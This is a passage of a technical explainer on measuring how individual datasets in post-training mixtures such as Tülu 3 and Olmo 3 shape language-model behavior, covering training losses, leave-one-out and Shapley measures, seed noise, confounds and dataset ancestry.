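# Tracing the behavior of post-trained language models to the datasets in their instruction and preference mixtures

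## What is in a post-training mixture, and what does it mean to trace a behavior to one part of it?

A language model becomes an assistant in two broad phases. First, a developer trains it to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) over trillions of tokens of text, mostly web pages. This phase often ends with mid-training, a shorter period of training on selected material that can include math, code and instruction-like text. The resulting base model continues documents well but answers questions erratically. In the second phase, post-training, the developer trains it to answer questions, decline requests, format its responses and stop roughly as intended. Post-training uses a comparatively small amount of data, which the developer combines into a mixture from many sources, including exercises that academics wrote, conversations that users donated and problems that other models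 generated.

Tracing a behavior means finding which part of the mixture caused it. A model may refuse harmless requests, write five paragraphs where one would do, or agree with a user who is wrong. Any of these behaviors could come from one dataset among dozens, from several together, or from pretraining.

The running example is Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory) applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released with all its data in November 2024. The recipe is old by the field's standards, but newer mixtures still include many of its datasets.

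### The stages and their losses

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes given answers to given prompts more probable. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the paper behind the first Tülu model, minimize this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j} m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the $j$-th token of a conversation, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The mask $m_j$ equals 1 if the token belongs to an assistant's answer and 0 if it belongs to the user, so prompts affect training only as context for the answers the model learns to produce. The sum runs over tokens, so long answers count for more. The average answer in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users shared, is about eleven times as long as the average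 answer in Flan V2, which repackages academic language tasks as instructions, so counting examples understates ShareGPT's share of the training signal.

Preference training works on pairs. Each preference pair has a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The older method first trains a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that gives an answer a single score. It borrows the Bradley–Terry model of paired contests, in which the probability that one contestant wins depends on the difference between the two scores:

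$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a probability. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing from the model it started as.

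Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. The penalized problem has a known solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale. Solving that for $r$ expresses the reward as a ratio of two models' probabilities plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry difference the prompt term cancels, which leaves

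$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole answer $y$ given the prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that copy. Tülu 3 uses a variant that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens.

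Both preference losses compare a chosen answer with a rejected one. A trait that the two answers share therefore provides little training signal, and the same answer can push a model in opposite directions depending on which answer it is paired with. Reading only the chosen answers is not enough to predict the effect of a preference dataset.

The last stage of Tülu 3's training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The datasets for this stage contain prompts with a checker, such as a program that compares the final number in a math answer with the known solution, but no responses for the model to imitate. The model generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that pass more likely.

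### What Tülu 3 contains

The release's index page, Ai2's *tulu 3 datasets*, lists an SFT mixture of about 939,000 examples and separate preference mixtures for the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The SFT examples come from 19 datasets, which range in size from 240 examples of fixed answers about the model itself to 149,960 synthetic math problems, each written around an invented persona. Five math datasets supply about 36% of the examples, two code datasets about 15%, and three safety datasets (CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak) about 12%. Another 100,000 examples come from WildChat, a log of real users' conversations with OpenAI's models.

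The preference mixture for the 8B model has 271,409 pairs:

| Part of the mixture | Pairs | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SFT reused, off-policy | 96,911 | prompts from the SFT mixture, answers from a pool of other models |
| IF-augmented | 65,530 | existing prompts with an added constraint to follow |
| UltraFeedback (cleaned) | 41,635 | prompts from an earlier public preference dataset |
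| Persona IF | 19,890 | synthetic prompts with explicit constraints |
| SFT reused, on-policy | 19,444 | prompts from the SFT mixture, with answers from the Tülu 3 SFT model in the comparison |
| WildChat reused | 17,207 | real users' prompts that the SFT mixture also contains |
| WildChat IF | 10,792 | real users' prompts that include constraints |

("IF" stands for instruction following.) The rows divide the mixture by more than one criterion. The on-policy and off-policy rows draw prompts from the same pool but differ in which models wrote the answers, while the WildChat and UltraFeedback rows differ in where the prompts came from. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers in most of the mixture, so deleting any one row leaves the influence of GPT-4o's ratings in the rest.

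### What counts as a source

In most experiments a source is a named dataset, because that is the unit developers download and mix. But a dataset can keep its name from one mixture to the next while the text that the model learns to reproduce changes. For example, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, reused much of Tülu 3's data to instruction-tune Ai2's later family of models. For the SFT mixture, they replaced answers by older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1.

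A source can also be a pool of prompts, and several training stages often use the same pool. WildChat supplies 302,406 prompts to Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT mixture and 30,248 to its preference mixture. WildChat's effect on the model can therefore mean at least three things, depending on whether the experimenter removes it from SFT, from preference training or from both. A pool's topic also doesn't determine its effect. When Ettinger and colleagues raised the share of coding prompts in the preference data, scores on coding benchmarks fell. They point out that a prompt's topic does not reliably indicate how the two answers to it differ, and the DPO loss acts on that difference.

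The model that wrote the answers is a third candidate. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts from the preference mixture of OLMo 2 1B, a small Ai2 model, and regenerated every answer. The original answers came from many models and were ranked by a judge model. In the new data, each prompt had two answers, and the larger model's answer was always marked as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected. DPO on the original pairs raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. DPO on the regenerated pairs lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several choices of the two models. Because the prompts were identical, a list of the mixture's prompt datasets could not explain any of the difference.

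Curci and colleagues trace the failure to style. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A rule that prefers the answer with bullet points, and breaks ties at random, picks the chosen answer 70% of the time, and DPO can learn this rule instead of quality. When the answers come from many sources, such regularities partly average out.

That experiment also changed the labeler, from a judge model to a rule based on model size. The labeler is the last of the usual meanings of "source", and tracing a behavior to it means asking what the model would have learned from the same answers if someone else had picked the winners. Under a size rule, the labeler's effect can't be separated from that of the answer-writers, because knowing which model wrote an answer already tells you its label. Still, Curci and colleagues found that adding more answer-writers,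 again without a judge, recovered some of the loss for most of the models they tested, which suggests that authorship matters apart from labeling. Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data combines pairs labeled by size (Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B) with pairs judged by a GPT model, and Ettinger and colleagues report that the combination beat either kind alone.

### The counterfactual question

Whatever the unit, asking whether a source is responsible for a behavior means asking what the model would do if that source had been absent. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats the natural ground truth as the result of removing a subset of the data, retraining under the same procedure and comparing the two models. *GUDA* (2026), a study of image generators, applies the idea to groups of examples and uses "counterfactual" to mean a comparison between models trained with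 and without the group.

A dataset can be "absent" in more than one way. Without WildChat's 100,000 examples, Tülu 3's SFT run would be shorter, unless the experimenter repeated other data to fill the gap, in which case the model would train more on those other sources. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing data, changing its weight and replacing the mixture are distinct counterfactuals, and that an estimate for one does not support conclusions about another.

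Post-training also complicates tracing because later data can depend on earlier data. The on-policy pairs in Tülu 3's preference mixture include answers from its SFT model. If a researcher drops a source from SFT but reuses those pairs unchanged, the answers reintroduce some trace of that source. Similarly, SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the SFT version of Olmo 3 Think, the family's reasoning model. An experiment on the Instruct mixture therefore starts from a model that has already been through one round of post-training, and deleting a dataset from that mixture does not remove what the model learned from the Think mixture.

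The counterfactual question is different from a search for training examples that resemble the behavior, though people easily confuse the two. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports or matches an output, from contributive attribution, which finds the training data that influenced it. Methods that estimate influence sometimes flag examples whose content is unrelated to the output, and an example that matches the output perfectly may have made no difference to it. For instance, the SFT mixture of Tülu 3 has three safety datasets, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. A refusal might look just like an example in CoCoNot, but the model might still refuse without CoCoNot because the other two datasets remain. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*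 (2026) notes that for images, too, measuring how much a picture resembles training images is different from measuring how it depends on them.

The data that caused a behavior is not necessarily the data a developer should change to fix it, and adding examples that played no part in the original problem may work better. Matlin and colleagues describe a pretraining experiment in which Zachary Coalson's team traced toxic output in a small model, Pythia-160M, to individual documents. The attribution pointed to something real, but deleting whole documents was too coarse a way to use it. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Keeping the documents and penalizing small clusters of toxic tokens during training reduced toxicity by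 a factor of four to ten.

### Why the evidence comes from open models

Retraining a model without one of its data sources requires the full list of sources, the training settings and the model from just before the stage in question. Few developers release all of these. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish open-weight models, whose developers publish the finished parameters, from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the data and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B is open-weight, but Alibaba did not release its base model. Outsiders can train such a model on additional data and observe the effect, but they cannot remove one of its original datasets without knowing what it was. They can do even less with a model that is available only as a paid service.

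Intermediate checkpoints narrow the search before any retraining. On IFEval, a test of explicit instructions such as a required number of words, the 7B version of Olmo 3 Think scores 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after DPO and 88.2 after reinforcement learning, so a search for the source of that skill should begin with the last stage. After a shorter reinforcement-learning run, the model scored 82.3 with the DPO stage and 82.8 without it, which supports this, though these are single runs. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies how post-training changes what models do with information they already represent. It uses OLMo models and the Swiss Apertus partly because their developers released a checkpoint after each stage.

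A researcher who has the training data can come close to training the counterfactual model, the one that different data would have produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) restarts OLMo 2 1B from Ai2's checkpoint at step 1,907,359, with the optimizer state intact. At every position in the mid-training data, the data loader then supplies either Ai2's original chunk or a substitute. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning follow with identical settings for the treated model and its control. Researchers can also trace behavior to individual preference pairs. Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced part of a rise in Olmo's compliance with harmful requests to specific published pairs and then tested changes to the data.

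Tracing behavior to data is also more practical in post-training because post-training takes less time than the earlier stages. Ai2 spent roughly 56 days training Olmo 3 Think 32B, about nine of them on post-training, and post-training a small model takes far less time.

Even fully open post-training mixtures can depend on models whose own training data is unpublished. GPT-4o ranked many of Tülu 3's preference pairs, GPT-4.1 rewrote answers for Olmo 3, and Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses in Olmo 3's size-labeled pairs. A researcher can show that a habit entered Olmo 3 through a particular dataset, but if the habit came from the model that wrote the answers, the researcher can't trace it to that model's training data.

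## How is the effect of one dataset measured?

A dataset's effect on a model depends heavily on the rest of the mixture. A safety dataset can raise a model's test score by 22 points if the model was trained on no other safety data, but by only one point if it was.

### Four definitions

Let $N$ be a mixture of $n$ sources, and let $V(S)$ be the score of a model after training on a subset $S$ of them. The score can measure any behavior, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. $V(\varnothing)$ is the base model's score. Runs on the same data give slightly different models, so $V(S)$ is the average score over many runs.

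The leave-one-out effect of source $i$ is the change when an experimenter removes it from the full mixture and retrains:

$$\text{LOO}_i = V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The single-source effect starts from the other end, with a base model that trains on source $i$ and nothing else:

$$\text{Single}_i = V(\{i\}) - V(\varnothing)$$

A size-matched swap fills the gap that source $i$ leaves with replacement data $R_i$, so that the number of training steps stays fixed:

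$$\text{Swap}_i = V(N) - V\big((N \setminus \{i\}) \cup R_i\big)$$

A swap always measures the source's effect relative to that of its replacement. If $R_i$ consists of new general conversations, for example, the swap compares the effect of source $i$ with that of general conversations.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. Imagine adding the sources one at a time in a random order and noting how much the score changes when source $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) writes it for data sources as

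$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the sources in $S$ come before $i$. The values of all the sources add up to the total gain, $V(N) - V(\varnothing)$. Interchangeable sources get equal values, a source that never changes the score gets zero, and a source's values on two tests add up to its value on their summed score. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) applies Shapley values to whole preference datasets, with a score based on the trained model's behavior.

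### A worked example

Suppose a mixture consists of two safety datasets, A and B, with very similar content. The base model scores 70 on a safety test. Training on either dataset alone raises the score to 92, and training on both raises it to 93.

The leave-one-out effect of A is 93 − 92 = 1. Its single-source effect is 92 − 70 = 22. A contributes 22 points if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 11.5. B has the same three values.

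A developer who must delete A from the finished mixture, perhaps because of its license, needs the leave-one-out effect and should expect to lose one point. Someone with no safety data who is considering A needs the single-source effect. The Shapley value divides credit for the 23-point gain between two datasets that could each have produced most of it. A's share doesn't predict the outcome of any training run, because adding or removing A never changes the score by 11.5 points.

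The leave-one-out effects are easy to misread here. Each dataset looks dispensable, but deleting both costs 23 points. The interaction between them captures this:

$$I_{AB} = V(\{A,B\}) - V(\{A\}) - V(\{B\}) + V(\varnothing)$$

In the example, the interaction is 93 − 92 − 92 + 70 = −21. An interaction of zero would mean that the two effects add. With only two sources, the interaction also equals the leave-one-out effect minus the single-source effect (1 − 22), so an experimenter who has measured both can calculate it without further measurements.

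In the opposite case, two datasets raise the score only when used together. Suppose dataset C contains worked solutions to math problems, and dataset D teaches the model to end with an answer line that an automatic grader can read. With C alone, the model solves more problems, but the grader can't find the answers. If the model is trained only on D, it formats its answers correctly but still gets problems wrong. The score is 20 with neither dataset or with just one, and 50 with both.

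| Measure | A (overlaps with B) | C (needs D) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 30 |
| Single-source effect | 22 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 11.5 | 15 |
| Interaction with the other dataset | −21 | +30 |

Testing C alone would lead a developer to discard it. Leave-one-out effects instead overstate what the datasets contribute, since the effects for C and D add up to 60 although the total gain is only 30.

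Both kinds of interaction appear in pretraining. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) fits a model of benchmark performance with a separate term for each pair of text domains. The largest positive terms are for code with science (+2.55) and code with math (+2.40), and the clearest negative term is for math with books. These are coefficients in a fitted model, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison of four training runs with both domains, each domain alone, and neither.

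### How much identical runs differ

A removal experiment compares two training runs, but even runs on identical data differ, because the random seed changes details such as the order of the examples. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports results from repeating its SFT run with several seeds. Five runs of the 8B model had average benchmark scores of 59.9, 60.1, 59.8, 59.8 and 59.8. Three runs of the 70B model scored 71.8, 70.0 and 72.6. The standard deviations are about 0.13 and 1.33 points, so the larger model's average varied about ten times as much.

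What size of effect could such runs detect? Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give the standard formula for the number of runs $k$ that each version of a mixture needs:

$$k \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the true effect. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect and a 90% chance of detecting a real one. With one run per version, the smallest detectable change in the average is about 0.6 points for the 8B model and 6.1 for the 70B model. Five runs per version reduce it to about 0.3 points at 8B, and three reduce it to about 3.5 at 70B. Detecting a one-point change in the 70B average would take 38 runs with the source and 38 without it.

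When Lambert and colleagues removed groups of datasets from the 8B mixture, the average score fell by 1.2 to 2.1 points, well above the noise at that size. Drops of that size in single 70B runs would be weak evidence of an effect. The 8B comparison also slightly overstates the contribution of the removed data, because Lambert and colleagues kept the best SFT run at each size as the final model. Their baseline score of 60.1 is therefore the best of five seeds, about 0.2 points above the mean.

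These thresholds are rough, because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. A 95% interval for the 70B figure runs from about 0.7 to 8.4. Individual benchmarks also vary more than an average of twelve. If all twelve were equally noisy and independent, each would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 points at 8B, and a single pair of runs could detect a change of about 2 points on one of them. Interactions are even harder to detect. Estimating one takes four versions of the mixture, and each version needs twice as many runs as it would for a simple difference of the same size.

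Some training setups are far noisier than Tülu 3's. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and compared training sets. They then repeated one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured. They calculate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per version.

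In the same three runs, though, the model always reasoned in Greek, and its typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The share of answers missing the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A noise estimate for one behavior is therefore a poor guide to the noise in another, and few researchers make such estimates for behavior. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which repeats instruction tuning with three seeds to study cognitive biases, notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

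### What else changes along with the data

More seeds reduce random error, but they can't correct for other differences between the runs, most commonly in training length. Tülu 3's SFT recipe makes two passes over the data in batches of 128, which takes about 14,700 steps for the full mixture. Removing WildChat cuts about 1,560 steps, and removing the five math datasets cuts about 5,200. The model still sees each remaining example twice, but on a shorter learning-rate schedule.

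A size-matched swap keeps the number of training steps the same, but that number may not suit both mixtures. *mSFT* (2026) finds that excluding even a small part of an SFT mixture shifts the best stopping points for the remaining tasks by different amounts. A swap should also match the length of the answers, since longer answers count for more in SFT.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos show how much a size-matched control can change a conclusion. From a pool of 62,562 reasoning examples, they selected 15,607 for features such as backtracking and checking, and predicted that training on these would beat training on a random sample of the same size by more than 2 points. Training on the selected examples gave a score of 69.5, the same as training on the whole pool, while the random sample gave 69.0. An earlier pattern in their results had suggested that smaller datasets were better, but it came from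 comparing subsets of different collections.

The learning rate raises a similar problem, since a setting that suits the full mixture may not suit the reduced one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small GPT-2 model on two versions of a web corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The original version gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, and the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one. They explain the reversal with a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\ell$ the loss on the training data and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the loss on the test text, one step changes the test loss by approximately

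$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^{T} H \,\nabla \ell$$

The first term measures how well the training data moves the model in a direction that lowers the loss on the test text. The second depends on the curvature of the test loss, given by the matrix $H$, and grows with the square of the learning rate. A dataset with a better direction can therefore lower the test loss less than another dataset does once the learning rate is large enough.

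Wang and colleagues recommend judging each dataset using the training settings that work best for it. Where that takes too much compute, they recommend small trial runs with a very low learning rate. The low rate raised the rank correlation between their small models and tuned one-billion-parameter models to above 0.95 across 23 pretraining datasets. They ranked the datasets by how well the models predicted text, so the result may not hold for behaviors such as refusal, which might barely appear after training at such a low rate.

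A benchmark can also mislead if the dataset contains its questions, because removing the dataset then lowers the score even if the model's skill is unchanged. Lambert and colleagues flagged a test question if more than half of its tokens fell within eight-token sequences that it shared with a single training prompt. Using this method, they removed 11.3% of the math dataset NuminaMath-TIR because of overlap with the MATH benchmark. The method catches a problem in which only the numbers differ, but it can miss a paraphrase.

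When another model judges the answers, its scores may depend on a trivial feature of the text. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a judge model to assess the grammar of one fine-tuned model, which scored worse than it had before fine-tuning. The judge was failing correct answers because a software bug had put a stray marker in front of them. With the bug fixed, the model scored better after fine-tuning than before.

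Automatic grading produced a similar error. All 12 fine-tuned models seemed to lose about 3 points on commonsense questions, but the loss became a gain of 1.7 points when the questions required a constrained answer format. The 12 replications did not expose the problem because they all used the same flawed measurement.

Testing more behaviors increases the expected number of false positives. Removing each of Tülu 3's 19 SFT datasets in turn and checking 12 benchmarks gives 228 comparisons. If no dataset had any effect, about 11 comparisons would still pass a 5% significance test. Dividing the 5% threshold by 228 (the Bonferroni correction) limits false positives but makes the smallest detectable effect about 50% larger. Experimenters can also confirm findings on tests that were not used to choose the data. Lambert and colleagues kept a second set of benchmarks for this purpose and did not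 look at the scores during development.

### Datasets with common ancestors

Overlap like that between A and B is common, because many datasets are built from other datasets. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to trace each dataset's sources through documentation, papers and code repositories. Starting from 83 widely used post-training datasets, they found a network of 430 datasets with 971 links of inheritance. Math datasets had especially deep ancestry, averaging almost three generations. In the network, 19 other datasets drew directly on the training problems of the MATH benchmark, and 14 on those of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

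Sometimes a dataset includes the same material twice. Fast-Math-R1-SFT draws on both OpenR1-Math-220k and Light-R1-SFTData, which itself contains OpenR1-Math-220k. An experimenter who removed OpenR1 by name would leave its content in the mixture through Light-R1-SFTData, and might conclude that it had no effect. Li and colleagues found that 46.48% of the entries in open-instruct-v1, a compilation of instruction datasets, are redundant. They counted only exact matches of instruction, input and output, so this figure excludes rewritten copies.

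Tülu 3's datasets overlap too. Its preference data includes prompts from Flan V2, but it also includes UltraFeedback, a compilation that draws on Flan V2, and IF-augmented prompts from the SFT mixture of Tülu 2, which used Flan V2 as well. Deleting the Flan V2 dataset could therefore leave some of its prompts in the other two sources. Lambert and colleagues dealt with this problem when they excluded ShareGPT over doubts about its legal status. They also removed the part of UltraFeedback that came from ShareGPT, and they rejected HelpSteer2 because its prompts used ShareGPT.

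Common ancestry also distorts Shapley values. Suppose the mixture in the worked example contains a second copy of A under another name. The copy adds nothing, so the total gain is still 23 points. But B now comes first in only a third of the orders, so its value falls from 11.5 to 8, while the two copies of A get 7.5 each. A dataset's credit therefore depends partly on how the other data is divided into datasets. Removing duplicates before the experiment, or treating related datasets as one source, avoids this.

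Benchmark questions also pass from source datasets to the datasets built from them. Caco-1.3M indirectly acquired 37.95% of the Omni-MATH benchmark's questions through two of its source datasets. Records of each dataset's sources can reveal such cases without a search through every example. But these records depend on honest and complete documentation, and Li and colleagues can't recover a source that a dataset's creators failed to report.

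### The cost of training every combination

Measuring every interaction among $n$ datasets requires training a model on each of the $2^n$ subsets, which is 524,288 models for Tülu 3's 19 SFT datasets. One 8B run on the full mixture took six hours on 32 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. An average subset has half the data, so training on every subset would take about 50 million GPU-hours. Training only on the full mixture and on the 19 mixtures that each leave out one dataset would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

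Shapley values can be estimated by sampling random orders in which sources are added, without training on every subset. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses 64 orders and stores results to reuse when a subset recurs. With 19 sources, 64 orders would still require up to 1,153 training runs, or about 110,000 GPU-hours at Tülu 3's scale, before any repeats with new seeds.

Merging offers a cheaper approximation. The experimenter trains one model on each source, always from the same starting point, and averages the weights of the models for any subset of interest:

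$$\tilde\theta(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the full set of weights after training on source $i$. Nineteen training runs would then be enough to approximate a model trained on any subset of the sources, although each merged model would still need testing.

*Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (Na, Magnusson and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on continued pretraining with academic papers and Wikipedia. The study compared merged models with models trained on the combined data, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For pairs of data portions, the two sets of perplexities on text from other domains had a correlation of 0.96 for academic papers and 0.99 for Wikipedia. Evaluating all 231 pairs of academic fields would take 640 GPU-hours with merging and 2,688 with ordinary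 training. But the study compared only mixtures with the same number of parts. That is more like swapping one dataset for another of the same size than removing one, which compares $n$ sources with $n-1$.

Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025) provide a more relevant test in *Merge to Mix*, because they fine-tuned a Llama 3 8B chat model on all 63 combinations of six datasets, most of them Japanese. Across language tasks, the scores of merged and jointly trained models had an average correlation of 0.57. This was enough to choose good mixtures. After joint training, the subsets selected by merging averaged 0.489, compared with 0.403 for all six datasets together and 0.512 for the best subsets. But the correlation is too weak to estimate the effect of one dataset to within a point or two, since it accounts for only about a third of the variation in the jointly trained models' scores.

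Merged models can also rank mixtures well while getting their scores wrong. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 96 reference models on different pretraining mixtures. The merged models' ranking of these mixtures had a correlation of 0.81 with the reference models' ranking, and required about a sixth of the compute of equally accurate small training runs. But on math benchmarks the merged models reached only 68% of the reference models' scores. The difference between two merged models' scores could therefore show the right direction of an effect but misstate its size. *MergeMix* (2026) uses the same kind of averaging to search for mid-training proportions, where a correct ranking is enough.

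Merging assumes that training changes the weights only slightly, so that the changes from separate datasets add up to approximately the change from training on them together. A merged model can still show that two datasets are redundant, because scores don't rise in proportion to changes in the weights. But it can't reproduce how training on one dataset changes what the model learns from the next. The approximation also gets worse with longer training. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) finds that overtraining the separate models harms the merged one, so the training length that gives the best model for each dataset may be too long for merging. Merging is therefore most useful for choosing which removals to test with a real training run, whereas methods that score individual training examples are meant to avoid retraining altogether.

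## Which instruction datasets account for which skills?

In the first Tülu study (2023), the classic single-source experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 13B separately on each of 12 instruction datasets, and on mixtures of them. The model is long outdated, but the experiment shows how differently datasets can affect the same base model.

### One dataset at a time

| Training data | Grade-school math | MMLU | HumanEval | TyDiQA | AlpacaEval |
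|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.5 | 42.3 | 28.6 | 43.2 | – |
| CoT | 40.0 | 44.2 | 23.7 | 47.8 | 6.0 |
| SuperNI | 4.0 | 49.7 | 12.9 | 50.2 | 4.2 |
| Flan V2 | 20.0 | 50.6 | 16.8 | 47.2 | 3.2 |
| Code-Alpaca | 13.5 | 42.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 | 15.8 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 16.5 | 46.9 | 36.6 | 23.5 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 27.0 | 49.3 | 34.1 | 30.5 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of seven datasets | 40.5 | 49.3 | 35.9 | 45.6 | 56.5 |

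MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, HumanEval has short Python problems, and TyDiQA has questions in 11 languages, each about a given passage. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the tested model's answers to open-ended requests with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

Math has the clearest source, a dataset called CoT ("chain of thought") that contains academic problems with reasoning steps written by people. Training on CoT raised the math score from 14.5 to 40.0, one question short of the mixture's score on the 200-question test. On a test this small, a change of three or four points could easily be chance, but CoT's gain is far larger. CoT mostly taught the model to work through problems in writing, though. When the model had to answer immediately, training on CoT raised its score only from 7.0 to 12.5,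 and training on the mixture lowered it to 4.5.

SuperNI, a collection of academic language tasks with short answers, lowered the math score to 4.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model trained on data without worked reasoning loses the ability to produce it. Short answers alone don't explain the drop, because Flan V2 has even shorter answers and raised the score to 20.0. Flan V2 includes most of SuperNI's tasks but also some chain-of-thought examples, and a small number of these may be enough to prevent the drop. If so, the effect of training on SuperNI alone is a poor predictor of its tasks' effect in a mixture.

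Several of the other scores also mix skill with format. Eleven of the 12 datasets raised the MMLU score when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also contained five solved examples, the base model scored higher and only five datasets improved on it, so some of the apparent gain in knowledge probably came from practice at answering multiple-choice questions. The HumanEval scores in the table count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works. By that measure, GPT4-Alpaca, a general dataset with answers by GPT-4, scored higher than Code-Alpaca. With one attempt per problem, Code-Alpaca was the only dataset that improved on the base model (from 16.2 to 21.3, or about eight more problems).

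The TyDiQA results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to a lack of multilingual training data, but training on Open Assistant, which contains conversations in many languages, also lowered the score, from 43.2 to 33.4. The test measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that gives long answers can lose points even when they are correct.

### Why ShareGPT alone beat the mixture

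The model trained only on ShareGPT won 70.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, while the model trained on the mixture, which included all of ShareGPT, won 56.5%. The models trained only on GPT4-Alpaca (63.1%) and only on Open Assistant (58.1%) also had higher win rates than the mixture model, although the mixture included both datasets.

Wang and colleagues concatenated the datasets and made two passes over the result, so both models saw every ShareGPT conversation equally often. The difference came from the other data in the mixture. CoT and Flan V2 supplied about 41% of its examples, with answers that averaged 53 and 31 tokens, and models trained on either one won at most 6% of their comparisons. The mixture taught the model to give both long, conversational answers and very short ones, and an open-ended request can trigger either. The short answers diluted ShareGPT's effect by competing with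 its style, so adding more ShareGPT data would help only by outweighing them.

It is unclear how much weight the short answers had in training. ShareGPT made up a third of the examples but at least two-thirds of the answer tokens, judging by the average lengths that Wang and colleagues report. If every token had counted equally, a small minority of tokens would have caused the 14-point drop. Lambert and colleagues, working on Tülu 3, later found that a widely used training library could average the loss within each example before averaging across examples, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. If the first Tülu models were trained this way, ShareGPT's share of the weight was closer to a third.

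The gap also appeared in the 7B, 30B and 65B models, at between 7 and 14 points, so it was not an accident of one training run. But the model trained on the mixture beat the ShareGPT model by 13.5 points on math and 15.1 on TyDiQA, and AlpacaEval scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in a model's answers, so the gap doesn't mean that the ShareGPT model was better overall. A developer who dropped CoT and Flan V2 from the mixture would probably recover much of the win rate but lose most of the math advantage.

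### Removing datasets from a full mixture

Lambert and colleagues did the opposite with Tülu 3, removing one group of datasets at a time from the full SFT mixture and retraining the 8B model.

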